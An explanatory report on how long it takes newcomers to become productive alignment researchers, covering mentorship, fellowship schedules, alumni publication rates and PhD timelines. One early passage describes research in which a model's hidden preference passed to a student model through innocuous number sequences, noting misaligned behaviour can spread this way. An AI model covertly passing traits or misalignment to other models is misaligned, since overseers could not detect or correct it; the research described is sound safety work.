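# Mentor Time and Training Delays in Producing New Alignment Researchers

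## The path from newcomer to working alignment researcher

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Most of it today consists of experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The field is young, and 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research* estimated that only around 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022. It has grown since then. MATS (2026), a program that places newcomers with experienced researchers, reports supporting over 500 people under more than 100 mentors since late 2021.

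Newcomers to alignment research learn mostly by working under someone who already does the job, so new funding takes time to produce more research. A grant can pay a beginner's salary next month, but the beginner still has to learn, and someone has to find the time to teach them. If a donor doubles spending on alignment research today, how soon more good research appears depends largely on the training delay, which is the time from a person's decision to enter the field until they reach a stated level of productivity.

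### What the work looks like

An alignment researcher typically spends the day writing code (or directing AI agents that write it), running a test on a model, looking at the resulting plot and deciding what to try next. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, written for people who want to study what happens inside models, Nanda (2025) says that more than half of a project is often spent figuring out what is happening and what the plan should be. Once researchers have a hunch, they try to disprove it with further experiments, then write up whatever survives. A smaller group proves theorems or builds mathematical frameworks about how future systems might behave.

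*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model that preferred owls to other animals generated sequences of numbers. The blogger Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Subliminal Learning*, reproduces an example in which the teacher was given 693, 738 and 556 to extend and added 347 and 982. The researchers then trained a "student", a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on the numbers. Before this training, the student named the dolphin as its favorite animal. Afterwards it named the owl, though the training data had nothing to do with owls. The experiment matters because misaligned behavior can pass between models in the same way.

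Both lead authors were in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a mentored placement at an AI company, and they had six co-authors from five institutions. *Nature* published the work in 2026. According to Nature Asia, the work is limited because the traits were simple, such as favorite animals and trees, and nobody yet knows how the numbers carry them. Running an experiment like this takes ordinary programming skill, but it is harder to teach someone to think of the experiment and to know which more mundane explanations to rule out.

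### The stages

The usual route starts with an introductory course, often about a week with the course provider BlueDot, on what the alignment problem is and who works on it. The newcomer then learns to build and take apart a small language model, alone or at a bootcamp such as ARENA, before practicing research on small projects. Nanda recommends spending at most a month of full-time work on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, he recommends sprints of a week or two, dropping the project at the end of each sprint unless it looks very promising. Many people also do a part-time, unpaid online placement at this stage, alongside a job, so that they have a result to show.

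The next step is a fellowship, a funded and mentored research placement that lasts a few months. At MATS, the fellow and the mentor scope a project in the early weeks. The fellow writes a research plan, checks in regularly and presents a poster at the end. A staff member called a research manager helps fellows plan their projects, get past obstacles and finish, providing some of the support that the mentor would otherwise have to give.

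Kidd says in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a study that MATS published in 2024, that MATS would rather pick applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" than train even a fast learner from scratch. Counting training time from the first day of a fellowship therefore leaves out most of the preparation.

About three quarters of MATS fellows continue into a funded extension, during which the program expects them to work with high autonomy. Fellows then take jobs at AI companies, nonprofits or universities, or get grants for independent research. Some go on to lead other researchers, proposing projects, setting directions and mentoring trainees.

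Some researchers skip the fellowship stage. A PhD is the same kind of apprenticeship but takes years. 80,000 Hours wrote that the vast majority of research leads have one. Nanda does not, and thinks his career would have been far less successful if he had tried to get one. AI companies also run placements, like the one that produced the owl experiment. Other people get hired directly. *AI safety researcher career review* describes how Daniel Ziegler left a machine learning PhD at Stanford, spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI, and got the job. Finishing the PhD might have taken six years. But Ziegler had already started a doctorate in the subject, so the six weeks covered interview preparation and very little of his training.

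### Three levels of productivity

Kidd reports that most people need years to develop the skills for a meaningful contribution, while Nanda reports that people totally new to his subfield often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months at MATS. Both can be right, because they have different levels of productivity in mind.

*First output* is a paper or comparable result produced under supervision. *Independent work* means choosing and finishing useful projects with little supervision. A researcher is *able to supervise* when they can set research directions for others and mentor them well.

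A hypothetical software engineer decides in September 2025 to enter the field. She studies through the autumn and applies to MATS by its deadline of January 18, 2026. She gets an answer by early April, starts in June and presents her results at the end of August. Her training delay to first output is twelve months, of which she spends less than three with a mentor and more than four waiting between the application deadline and the first day. If she then wins an extension of six to twelve months and comes out of it picking her own projects, her training delay to independent work is 18 to 24 months. No program timetable gives a date by which she would be able to supervise. Her case is a lucky one, since MATS accepts about one applicant in twenty and she gets in on her first try.

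A first paper also shows less about its author than it seems to. *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026), a paper on how training language models against their own beliefs can make them misaligned, came out of a fellowship at LASR Labs in London. Its acknowledgments list compute, funding and organizational support from LASR, workspace from another organization and feedback from four people. Such support is normal and good, but the paper doesn't show what the same people would do alone. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and heard that three-month projects are often too short to show whether a fellow can work independently. Fellows who can and fellows who execute well only under close supervision may produce similar papers.

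The difference between trainees, independent researchers and supervisors matters to a donor. A trainee working toward a first output produces some research but takes up a mentor's time. An independent researcher produces research and needs little of anyone else's time. Only people who can supervise increase the number of newcomers the field can take next year.

### Why people learn it in person

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. For the classic study of it in science, *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a new gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had announced in 1970. Someone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days, but Collins found nobody who had built the laser from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a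 laboratory that had a working laser, or had taken on someone from one.

Decades later, in a *Q&A* with Physics Today (2021), Collins explained what the written accounts left out. The lead between a heavy capacitor and the top electrode had to be short. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode. People with only a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, and the laser didn't work because the lead was too long. Contact could also have taught people what to ignore. One laboratory lost perhaps six months and £2,000 over electrodes that it believed needed precise machining, while an American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail with complete success. Collins also found signs that the most helpful British laboratory became harder to reach as enquiries increased.

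The laser case applies only partly to alignment. Alignment experiments are mostly software, which a newcomer can copy and run, and Nanda calls his own subfield unusually easy to learn alone. But research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, scope them well and drop bad ones, is hard to write down.

Research taste develops slowly because feedback on it is rare. Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, points out that testing an idea often takes months. If each test takes three months, a researcher working alone learns only four times a year whether a choice was good. Olah suggests writing down a list of ideas, having a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discussing the disagreements. A mentor who rates twenty ideas in an afternoon provides as many judgments as five years of solo testing, though each is less informative than a test result. Nanda, in *My research process*,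 advises trainees to predict the mentor's answer before hearing it and to investigate every surprise.

Mentors can be wrong. Olah quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who said most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, and suspects that many PhD students would struggle to set their own research agenda from the start.

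The best large-scale evidence on mentoring comes from other sciences. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) traced 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, math and physics. They matched each mentor who later won a scientific prize with mentors who did not but were similar on eleven measures, such as citations and number of students. After further statistical controls, the future prizewinners' protégés were about twice as likely to win prizes as the other mentors' protégés. Protégés also did better when they worked on different topics from their mentor.

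Matching is weaker than random assignment, and the data do not show what passed between mentor and student. The university's magazine, Kellogg Insight, interprets it as tacit knowledge, which passes best face to face. For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' protégés had weaker records than their matched peers, averaging 28 citations a year against 37, and they pulled ahead only after that. If good mentoring can take a decade to show, counting trainees' early papers is a poor way to judge it.

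The same teaching may also produce very uneven results. *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge* (Miton and DeDeo, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which some students become near-perfect performers while others, given identical instruction, perform disastrously. This result comes from a model rather than data on alignment trainees, but it is a reason to distrust average training times.

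Universities provide the apprenticeship in most sciences, but few seem to provide it for alignment. Nanda singles out two academic labs for interpretability and adds an admittedly incomplete list of others. This is thin evidence, and 80,000 Hours notes that much relevant university work is not labeled "safety".

Getting hired also depends on personal contact. In its 2025 interviews, MATS found that employers relied above all on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of a trusted colleague who had. They gave ordinary academic references little weight because, they said, every professor calls their students brilliant. Employers are this careful because supervisors are scarce and don't have time for hires who need close guidance. So an engineer who has taught herself well may still have to wait until someone well known in the field has watched her work. A fellowship gives her both training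 and a mentor who can vouch for her, and both take the mentor's time.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

Training delay also differs by the kind of researcher. For the 2024 study, MATS interviewed 31 people, whom Kidd later described on the podcast Into AI Safety as leaders or hiring managers at the major AI safety labs. The sample also included funders, social scientists and policy experts. Kidd distinguishes three types of researcher based on these interviews. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. Connectors open new research directions by linking theory to experiment. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do the most good as managers and communicators. MATS puts its own research managers in this last group.

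Most organizations wanted iterators. Safety teams at the big AI companies ranked them ahead of amplifiers, while growing technical safety organizations of roughly 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers more. Many interviewees asked for something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. The three types also take very different amounts of time to produce. Someone with strong technical skills from another field may need six months or more of study to become a useful iterator. Organizations often hire outsiders with little background in AI safety as amplifiers. Connectors take longest, because the only good training is prolonged argument with people who already think about the subject, and those people are busy.

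The low demand for connectors may be misleading. One reader of the study objected that asking existing organizations how many connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Most small groups form around one connector's idea and have little use for a second, so their demand is weak evidence of how many new groups the field could use.

Opinion had also begun to shift by the end of 2025. Most of the technical organizations in the later MATS interviews expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over day-to-day experimental work. Organizations also foresaw less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. A donor who followed the 2024 answers would have funded mainly iterators, who train fairly quickly, but some of them would be entering the field just as AI agents became able to do the same work.

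## How long fellowships and lab programs take

Training program schedules partly determine how soon a newly funded trainee does useful work. Most full-time fellowships last three to six months, but applications close well before the program starts, and many fellows finish a first paper only after it ends.

### The MATS calendar

MATS closed applications for its Winter 2027 cohort on September 6, 2026. It scheduled central evaluations for September and gave mentors October and early November to interview and rank candidates. Offers were due by mid-November. The program will run for 12 weeks, from January 19 to April 10, 2027.

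A successful applicant waits 19 weeks to start 12 weeks of training. Selection takes about ten of those weeks, and the other nine fall between a mid-November offer and the first day.

Selection involves little work for the applicant. The first form takes a few hours, the coding test for empirical research takes another three to five, and mentors add their own interviews and tests. Applicants spend the rest of the selection period waiting for other people to read, score and rank applications. The gap after the offer is easier to justify, since fellows may have to leave jobs, get visas and move to Berkeley or London. Applicants can also keep earning and studying in the meantime. But both the selection period and the gap after the offer count toward the training delay, and paying fellows more would not shorten either.

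The main program's closing presentations come seven months after the deadline, which is about the earliest a winter fellow could have a first output. Most will not have a finished paper by then. Fellows who took the 2024 extension told MATS that they had only started to build momentum during the ten-week main phase and were far from publishable results. The software engineer in the previous section reached her first output after twelve months, counting her closing presentation. If she needed three to six months of the extension to finish a paper, she would reach that point after 15 to 18 months.

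MATS starts the extension about two weeks after the main program and funds it for 6 to 12 months. A winter fellow would finish it between late October 2027 and late April 2028. If the fellow can do independent work by then, the whole process will have taken about 14 to 20 months from the application deadline, with between a quarter and a little over a third of that spent waiting. MATS also offers a salaried residency for people who already have their own agenda. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists the residency at 6 to 24 months.

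How long it takes someone to become able to supervise is harder to determine, but there are individual cases. Sara Price was in the MATS extension that ran from April to July 2024. By January 2026, less than two years after the extension began, Anthropic listed her as a potential mentor for its fellows. She is probably among the fastest, since people who take longer or never supervise anyone do not appear on such lists.

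The 19 weeks also leave out the time people wait for an application deadline. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, with deadlines on January 18, June 7 and September 6. Someone who became ready to apply on a random day of that year would have waited about nine weeks on average for the next deadline. A rejection adds a longer delay. Someone MATS turned down in November can reapply for the summer cohort and, if the dates resemble those of 2026, start in June, four and a half months later than planned. Reapplying is common enough that MATS tells applicants it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

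### Company programs, Astra and part-time placements

The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a six-month pilot, planned for 10 to 15 fellows. Anthropic took applications until January 20, 2025 and scheduled the start for mid-March, eight weeks later. Anthropic wanted every fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. The owl paper came out that July, about four months after the planned start.

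Anthropic's fellowship now lasts four months. Although the program is shorter than it was, the total time from application deadline to completion did not always fall, because fellows waited longer to start. The deadline for the May and July 2026 cohorts was January 12. Fellows in the May cohort finished about eight months after the deadline, much like those in the pilot, and fellows in the July cohort finished about two months after that. The wait has since shortened to about three months for the January 2027 cohort, which took applications until October 18, 2026.

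The Anthropic Fellows Program has grown to more than 200 fellows since early 2025, but not all of its new recruits will work on alignment. USC Viterbi's notice for students, *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, lists machine learning systems and reinforcement learning among the January tracks.

Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs a five-month fellowship called Astra. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, applications for the cohort that started on January 5, 2026 were due on September 26, 2025, with acceptances on November 6. The main program was scheduled to run until the end of March, with an extension until the end of June. The current cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and applications for its strategy and governance stream were due by May 3.

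The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which shares Constellation's workspace, had the same deadline. OpenAI (2026) promised successful applicants an answer by July 25 for a program running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a substantial output by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. The first cohort is still running, so there are no results yet.

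Google DeepMind's closest equivalent is its *Student Researcher Program*, a general AI research placement that lasts 12 to 24 weeks and takes only people enrolled in a degree. Others can work with the company's safety researchers through MATS, where Victoria Krakovna of its safety team is a mentor. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) write that their Google DeepMind team is trying to speed up its hiring process, but that it usually takes at least a couple of months.

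Part-time programs start sooner and provide less training. SPAR, a remote program, took applications until January 14, 2026 for projects running from February 16 to May 16. At 5 to 20 hours a week, a participant works roughly 65 to 260 hours, compared with 480 in a 12-week MATS program. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026) warns that newcomers will probably need several such placements in a row to get a strong result.

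The table also includes the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, whose winter cohort ERA will run from January 18 to March 26, 2027.

| Program | Deadline | First day | Wait | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows, pilot | Jan 20, 2025 | mid-March 2025 | 8 weeks | 6 months |
| Astra | Sept 26, 2025 | Jan 5, 2026 | 14 weeks | 12 weeks, then a 3-month extension |
| SPAR | Jan 14, 2026 | Feb 16, 2026 | 5 weeks | 3 months, part-time |
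| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | May 3, 2026 | Sept 14, 2026 | 19 weeks | 21 weeks |
| MATS, autumn | June 7, 2026 | Sept 28, 2026 | 16 weeks | 10 weeks, then an optional extension |
| MATS, winter | Sept 6, 2026 | Jan 19, 2027 | 19 weeks | 12 weeks, then an optional extension |
| ERA | Sept 13, 2026 | Jan 18, 2027 | 18 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Anthropic Fellows, current | Oct 18, 2026 | January 2027 | 11 to 15 weeks | 4 months |

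At MATS and ERA, the wait between the application deadline and the first day is longer than the main program. The small Anthropic pilot went from deadline to first day in two months, but a program that sorts thousands of applications and moves people across borders may need longer.

Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which analyzed more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, found that 21.5% had done more than one. Among ERA fellows, 20.2% went on to another fellowship. Suppose one of them finishes ERA in March 2027 and uses her work there to apply to MATS. The January deadline has passed, so she applies in June and, if the 2026 dates repeat, starts in late September and finishes in early December. By then, nearly 15 months have passed since she applied to ERA, and she has spent about 20 weeks of that time in a program.

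### What alumni achieved

In a notice from early 2026, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in its previous cohorts had produced papers and over 40% had received full-time offers. A later version of the notice, reproduced in University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, applies the 80% figure to only one earlier cohort. Anthropic now reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship and over 35% of past fellows have joined the company.

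The apparent decline in these numbers may not be real. Some people turn down offers, so the share who join will be lower than the share who receive offers. If the 65% includes fellows who have only just finished, some of them will publish later. Anthropic gives no dates for the papers, so its figures show roughly how many fellows reach a first output but very little about how fast.

Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. It does not say how large the cohort was or how long people took to find those jobs.

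In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the alumni it asked, 72 (46%) responded, and 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, so the standard for publication was often lower than for a conference paper.

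The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 49 said they had published. The share of all alumni who had published could therefore be anywhere from 31%, if no non-respondents had published, to 85%, if all of them had. It is probably below the 68% found among respondents, because people with good news are more likely to answer.

MATS also asked whether the program had made a difference, and 14% said it had sped up a publication by one to six months, while 10% said by more than six months. Seventy-eight percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 68% of respondents had published at all, so the 78% is presumably a share of a smaller group, and the figures for speed may be too.

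*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of the field's training programs, criticizes MATS for pooling "possibly" answers with "probably" answers. The objection is fair, because someone who thinks a paper would most likely have appeared anyway could still answer "possibly". The answers about speed are more useful for estimating training delay. They suggest that a minority of alumni published much sooner because of MATS, although they are guesses about what would have happened without the program.

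About 75% of fellows in the 2024 extension, which followed the main phase, finished and published a paper, a blog post, code or something similar. MATS followed up about five months after the extension ended and heard from 18 of the 36 fellows. Of those 18, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, another 22% were doing some safety-related work, and three people had no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded. These shares are rough because each respondent accounts for more than five percentage points. Still, they show that a finished paper did not lead straight to a job, and months of job hunting after an extension add to the delay before a researcher settles into independent work.

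### A rough delay curve

The best evidence on how quickly fellows publish comes from a website titled *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis*, dated May 10, 2026. It names no author or publisher, and MATS does not seem to have acknowledged it publicly. MATS staff or a contractor probably made it, because it uses applicant records and mentor evaluations that presumably only MATS holds, and it advises on MATS's next selection round. One note about a software bug ends with "Saved to project memory", which suggests an AI agent did much of the work.

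The tables on the site are more useful than the summaries. One summary ranks connections and credentials above skills among the benefits alumni credit to MATS, but better research or technical skill comes first in the survey table on the same page, with 32 mentions.

Two of the tables count publications, one using a tracker of alumni papers and the other using a survey from the third quarter of 2025 that 123 alumni answered. Both list fellows who took an extension separately from those who did not. The table below combines these two groups, so each row covers a whole cohort. Fellows who came back for a second cohort are counted only in the later one.

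| Cohort | Fellows in tracker | With a publication, May 2026 | Survey respondents | Reporting a publication, Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 51 | 33 (65%) | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| Summer 2024 | 75 | 57 (76%) | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 73 | 56 (77%) | 30 | 22 (73%) |
| Summer 2025 | 96 | 57 (59%) | 33 | 12 (36%) |
| Winter 2025–26 | 87 | 12 (14%) | none | none |

In both sets of figures, the newest cohort has published far less than the older ones, and the simplest explanation is that it has had less time. By May 2026, the winter 2025–26 fellows had had about six months to publish, according to the site, or closer to four if they started in January, as the coming winter's fellows will. The summer 2025 fellows had had about eleven months, and the winter 2024–25 fellows about sixteen.

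If the cohorts are treated as one group observed at different times, about 14% of fellows have a publication four months after their first day, about 59% after eleven months and about 77% after sixteen. Linear interpolation between the first two figures puts the 50% mark at around ten months. The first day comes 19 weeks after the application deadline, so the typical MATS fellow would have a publication about 14 months after applying. This is consistent with the *Roadmap*'s estimate that moving into AI safety takes a year or more in the median case.

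The curve is based on the assumption that the cohorts differ only in age, which is not quite true. The winter 2023–24 fellows have had the most time to publish but have published less than the two cohorts after them. MATS may have chosen stronger applicants in later years, or more of the later fellows may work on topics that suit short papers. If newer fellows are also faster, perhaps because AI agents write their code, the curve will overstate the delay for someone starting in 2027. Since the curve levels off at around three quarters, a fair number of fellows may never publish, or may do useful work that the tracker does not count. Half of all fellows have published by ten months, and the median among those who ever publish would be earlier.

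All ten survey respondents from winter 2023–24 reported a publication, but several months later the tracker found one for only 65% of that cohort. Some of the gap may come from blog posts that the tracker leaves out, but a gap would also be expected if successful alumni were more likely to respond. The analysis also counted blank answers as "no", which lowered the survey figures.

The drop from winter 2024–25 to summer 2025 is unlikely to be due to chance alone, even though the samples are small. For winter, 22 of 30 respondents gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) of about 56% to 86%. For summer, 12 of 33 gives about 22% to 53%, which does not overlap with the winter range. Sample size matters more for the oldest cohort, where ten out of ten respondents is compatible with a true share as low as 72%.

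The summer 2025 cohort appears in both sources, so its figures can be compared without mixing cohorts. In the third quarter of 2025, during or soon after their main program, 36% of respondents reported a publication. By May 2026, the tracker listed a publication for 59% of the whole cohort. If the early respondents were more likely to have published than their peers, the real increase was larger than 23 points.

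Fellows who took an extension were more likely to publish. Across the four cohorts from winter 2023–24 to summer 2025, the tracker lists a publication for 134 of 179 extended fellows (75%) and 69 of 116 others (59%). The extension does not explain the whole difference, because MATS reserves it for fellows who showed strong research potential in the main phase, and some of them would have published without it.

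Three quarters of all MATS fellows continue into an extension, and MATS accepts roughly 80% of those who apply for one. If both figures describe the same cohorts, about 94 of every 100 fellows apply and 75 get in. In 2024, MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants, or 72%. The share of all fellows is the right figure for forecasting how many will still be training next year. Multiplying it by the acceptance rate would count the same rejections twice.

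### What selection does to the results

These programs choose people who were likely to do well anyway. According to the selection analysis, MATS made offers to 126 of its 2,203 applicants (5.7%) for the summer 2026 cohort. The *Roadmap* reports that Anthropic took 32 fellows from more than 2,000 applications in fall 2025.

Neither program requires publications, but the *Roadmap* suggests, on anecdotal evidence, that the median person accepted to a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a top machine learning conference or something equivalent. If so, about half of these fellows could produce a paper before they started. The time they spend on their next paper shows how long an experienced person takes to finish a project in a new field, which is much easier than what a beginner has to do.

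The publication tracker gives some support for this. The analysis used information from before the program, such as education and coding scores, to predict which fellows would publish. Given one fellow who published and one who did not, it ranked the one who published higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the two most recent cohorts, reviewers' scores for the applicant's earlier publications were the strongest single predictor. The analysis probably overstates its accuracy, because it tested the predictions on the same fellows it had used to build them, and each cohort had only 21 to 87 fellows. Even a weaker result would mean that some of the difference between fellows already existed when they applied.

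The share of alumni with jobs in the field is also an unreliable measure of a fellowship's effect. MATS put this share at about 80% in an earlier announcement and now gives 75% for alumni from before 2026. But people who spend months applying to a safety fellowship are already unusually determined to work in safety, and some would have entered the field without it.

Strong applicants would probably not accept a fellowship's stipend if they had a full-time offer from a safety organization, so most fellows likely had nothing better available when they accepted. But someone without an offer in January may well have one by the autumn, in which case the fellowship may have shortened their training delay by eight months rather than several years.

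Measuring what the training adds requires knowing what equally promising people do without it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 75% of fellows publish within two years, and that 55% of equally strong applicants who were turned away also do. The program would then have added 20 publishing researchers per hundred places, and a donor who counted all 75 would overstate its effect almost fourfold. Clay called the question of how many people would have entered the field anyway "The Golden Egg" of such research. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, nobody seems to have answered it, and no program in the audit had a comparison group.

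The MATS waitlist is a better comparison group than the whole pool of rejected applicants, many of whom were never close to getting in. For summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 applicants highly enough to consider working with them. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on the waitlist. MATS could follow both groups for two years and count their papers and jobs the same way.

The groups would still differ because mentors ranked the waitlisted people lower, so the comparison should focus on people near the cutoff. Some waitlisted people will also get a place later, or go to Astra or Anthropic instead, so the study would measure the advantage of MATS over the next best option. Applicants want to know that, but a donor to the field also has to consider anyone who lost a place at Astra to someone from the MATS waitlist.

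With one cohort, split into groups of 126 and 63 people, the study would reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more in the share who publish. Pooling three cohorts of that size, about a year's worth at the current pace, would lower that threshold to about 12 points. A lottery among applicants whom mentors rate about equally would give a clearer answer, because chance alone would decide which group each applicant joined. It would take no extra mentor time, since the number of fellows would stay the same.

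## How long PhD study and mid-career moves take

Fellowships can be short because they admit people who already have most of the skills. Many fellows learned to do research at a university, where training takes years. The median US doctorate in computer science takes 5.7 years, and applying adds almost nine months. A student who meets the December 2026 deadlines would start in September 2027 and graduate around May 2033.

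PhD students publish long before they graduate, and they can leave early if they get a better offer. A PhD is therefore not as slow as it looks to anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years. People who finished their training years ago, in machine learning or another field, can skip most of the wait.

### Time to the degree

The 5.7-year median comes from a US government survey of new doctorate holders. NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex* covers 1,772 people who earned computer science doctorates in 2024. NCSES also found a 5.7-year median for 2023. The 2024 median was 6.8 years from the start of graduate school, which can include a master's degree elsewhere, and 8.0 years from the bachelor's degree. The graduates' median age was 30.4.

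These figures leave out everyone who quit or is still enrolled. *On the shoulders of students?* (Larivière, 2011) followed doctoral students who started between 2000 and 2002. By 2007, only about half of those in the natural sciences, engineering and health had finished. The data are old and cover far more than computing, but they suggest that a new student has a good chance of taking longer than 5.7 years or never graduating.

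European doctorates are shorter. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026), a study of where language-technology researchers publish, puts them at about three years, compared with five in North America and China. Both figures are rough. Jurgens uses the five-year figure only to estimate when students started if a record gives just the year they finished, and mentions the three-year figure in a footnote as a caveat. The five-year figure is also lower than the official US median. In *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, Jan Wehner, who started a PhD on AI safety in Germany and quit, says a PhD takes three to seven years depending on the country. European students usually need a master's degree first. If that takes two years, the total is about five, less than a year shorter than a US program that admits people straight from a bachelor's. Someone who already has a master's would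 save more than two years by going to Europe.

Chughtai (2024), in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, notes that many US PhD programs close applications on December 15 and start the following September. Someone who decides on a random day to apply waits on average six months for the deadline and nearly fifteen months to start the program. At MATS's 2026 pace, the same person would have waited about six months to start a fellowship.

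Applying takes a few days to a few weeks and costs around $80 per program in fees. Strong letters of recommendation are harder to get. Chughtai warns that good programs are very competitive and that applicants may struggle without letters from established researchers who have mentored them. So a PhD applicant, like a MATS applicant, often needs a mentor's time before the program begins.

### Time to a first paper

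Good data on how soon machine learning students publish are hard to find. Jurgens assembled records on 25,521 students who started a PhD between 2019 and 2024 and had a first-author paper, but the study covers where they published and gives no figure for how long it took. Anyone with the data could estimate this by comparing each student's start year with the year of their first paper. The estimate would need careful interpretation, because some of the papers may predate the PhD and the data exclude students who never published.

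Larivière found that doctoral students who publish are far more likely to finish quickly, in every group of disciplines. Publishing may draw students into their supervisor's research and help them make steady progress. Alternatively, the strongest students may be the ones who both publish and finish quickly.

The time to a PhD student's first paper can only be estimated roughly, because no median is available. Wehner describes spending months or a year on a single paper. A student who starts in September 2027 also has to find a topic and, in many US programs, choose a supervisor after arriving. A first paper between September 2028 and September 2029 seems reasonable, 21 to 33 months after the application deadline. By comparison, the typical MATS fellow publishes after about 14 months.

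Many students have already written a paper when they start a PhD, since a paper is the best evidence of research ability an applicant can offer. For them, the PhD does not speed up first output, so its value depends on what it adds later.

Independent work probably starts between the third year and the end of the degree. Josh Engels was partway through a PhD in interpretability when Nanda persuaded him to leave a few years early and join his team at Google DeepMind. In September 2025, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the hire was recent and that he was already convinced Engels was excellent. Engels is hardly typical, but his case shows that a student can be ready for a research job well before graduation, and that at least one major employer doesn't require a finished PhD.

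Learning to supervise usually takes longer than the PhD. Older PhD students often help younger ones, but researchers mostly learn to set directions for several people as postdocs, new professors or team leads. For a US student, six to nine years from applying to being able to supervise is a plausible range.

### Should anyone start a PhD now?

In January 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd described the AI timelines MATS was planning around. He used forecasts from the forecasting site Metaculus, with a central estimate of 2033 for AI that could pass a demanding two-hour Turing test and a 20% chance of it arriving by 2028. AI has advanced quickly since.

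On those numbers, a student who starts a PhD in 2027 would graduate around the time when such AI has a 50% chance of having arrived. In 2028 she would be in her first or second year and might not have published anything. Human research might still matter after such AI arrives, but anyone planning around short timelines can't count on graduating first.

The main argument for a PhD is that it trains people to lead research. Gleave (2024), in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, writes that newcomers undervalue the degree and that the alternatives are usually much worse at producing research leads. He also thinks many complaints about PhDs apply to any open-ended research job. Chughtai says students gradually learn which ideas deserve the effort by trying out their own and getting results. In a company, someone else often chooses which ideas to pursue. Nanda, who has no PhD,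 agreed in 2025 that a PhD is often the better place to learn to set a new agenda, because students can do what they want.

PhD study makes good sense if AI timelines are long, because research taste develops slowly. But someone who starts a PhD in 2027 may not lead a group until the mid-2030s. If advanced AI arrives in 2030, the field will by then have only the papers they wrote as a student.

The papers a student writes during a PhD may be reason enough to start one, because useful alignment research done in her second year contributes something whether or not she graduates. Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, thinks personal fit matters more than forecasts of when AI will arrive. But Lawsen also says that if AI arrives soon, it will probably come from scaling up current methods, and academics find it harder than company researchers to work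 on the largest models.

Wehner regularly thought of experiments he never ran because he didn't think he had enough compute. He also thinks academics often choose the wrong problems because they can't see which ones are urgent inside AI companies. He calls the lack of compute a medium-sized problem, since academics can still do interpretability, build benchmarks, look for ways to break a model's safeguards and train small models. Larger experiments require someone with a bigger budget to like the idea enough to take it up.

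Students may also learn slowly during a PhD. Wehner describes working alone for long stretches, with perhaps one supervision meeting a week, sometimes with a supervisor who isn't an expert in the topic. Nanda adds that the most famous supervisors are often the worst because they are too busy, and he has heard of supervisors who try to stop students from graduating to keep their labor. But he also says that differences between individual teams typically matter more than the difference between universities and companies, and he advises applicants to talk privately with a supervisor's current students.

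PhD students can also leave before finishing. Nanda says people often mistakenly assume they need to finish a PhD, and says students can often take a year's leave to try something else. Chughtai makes the same point but warns that dropping out may upset the supervisor and make academics warier of safety-minded applicants. Leaving can also be emotionally hard. Before starting his PhD, Wehner committed to reconsidering it later and quitting if it wasn't right for him, and he says this helped when the time came.

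In the NCSES data, 57.8% of the new computer science doctorate recipients held temporary visas. Students on these visas usually need to be enrolled or have an employer who will sponsor them to stay in the US, so they can't easily leave for a three-month fellowship or unpaid independent research. The same rules make a PhD attractive, because it offers several years of secure status along with funding.

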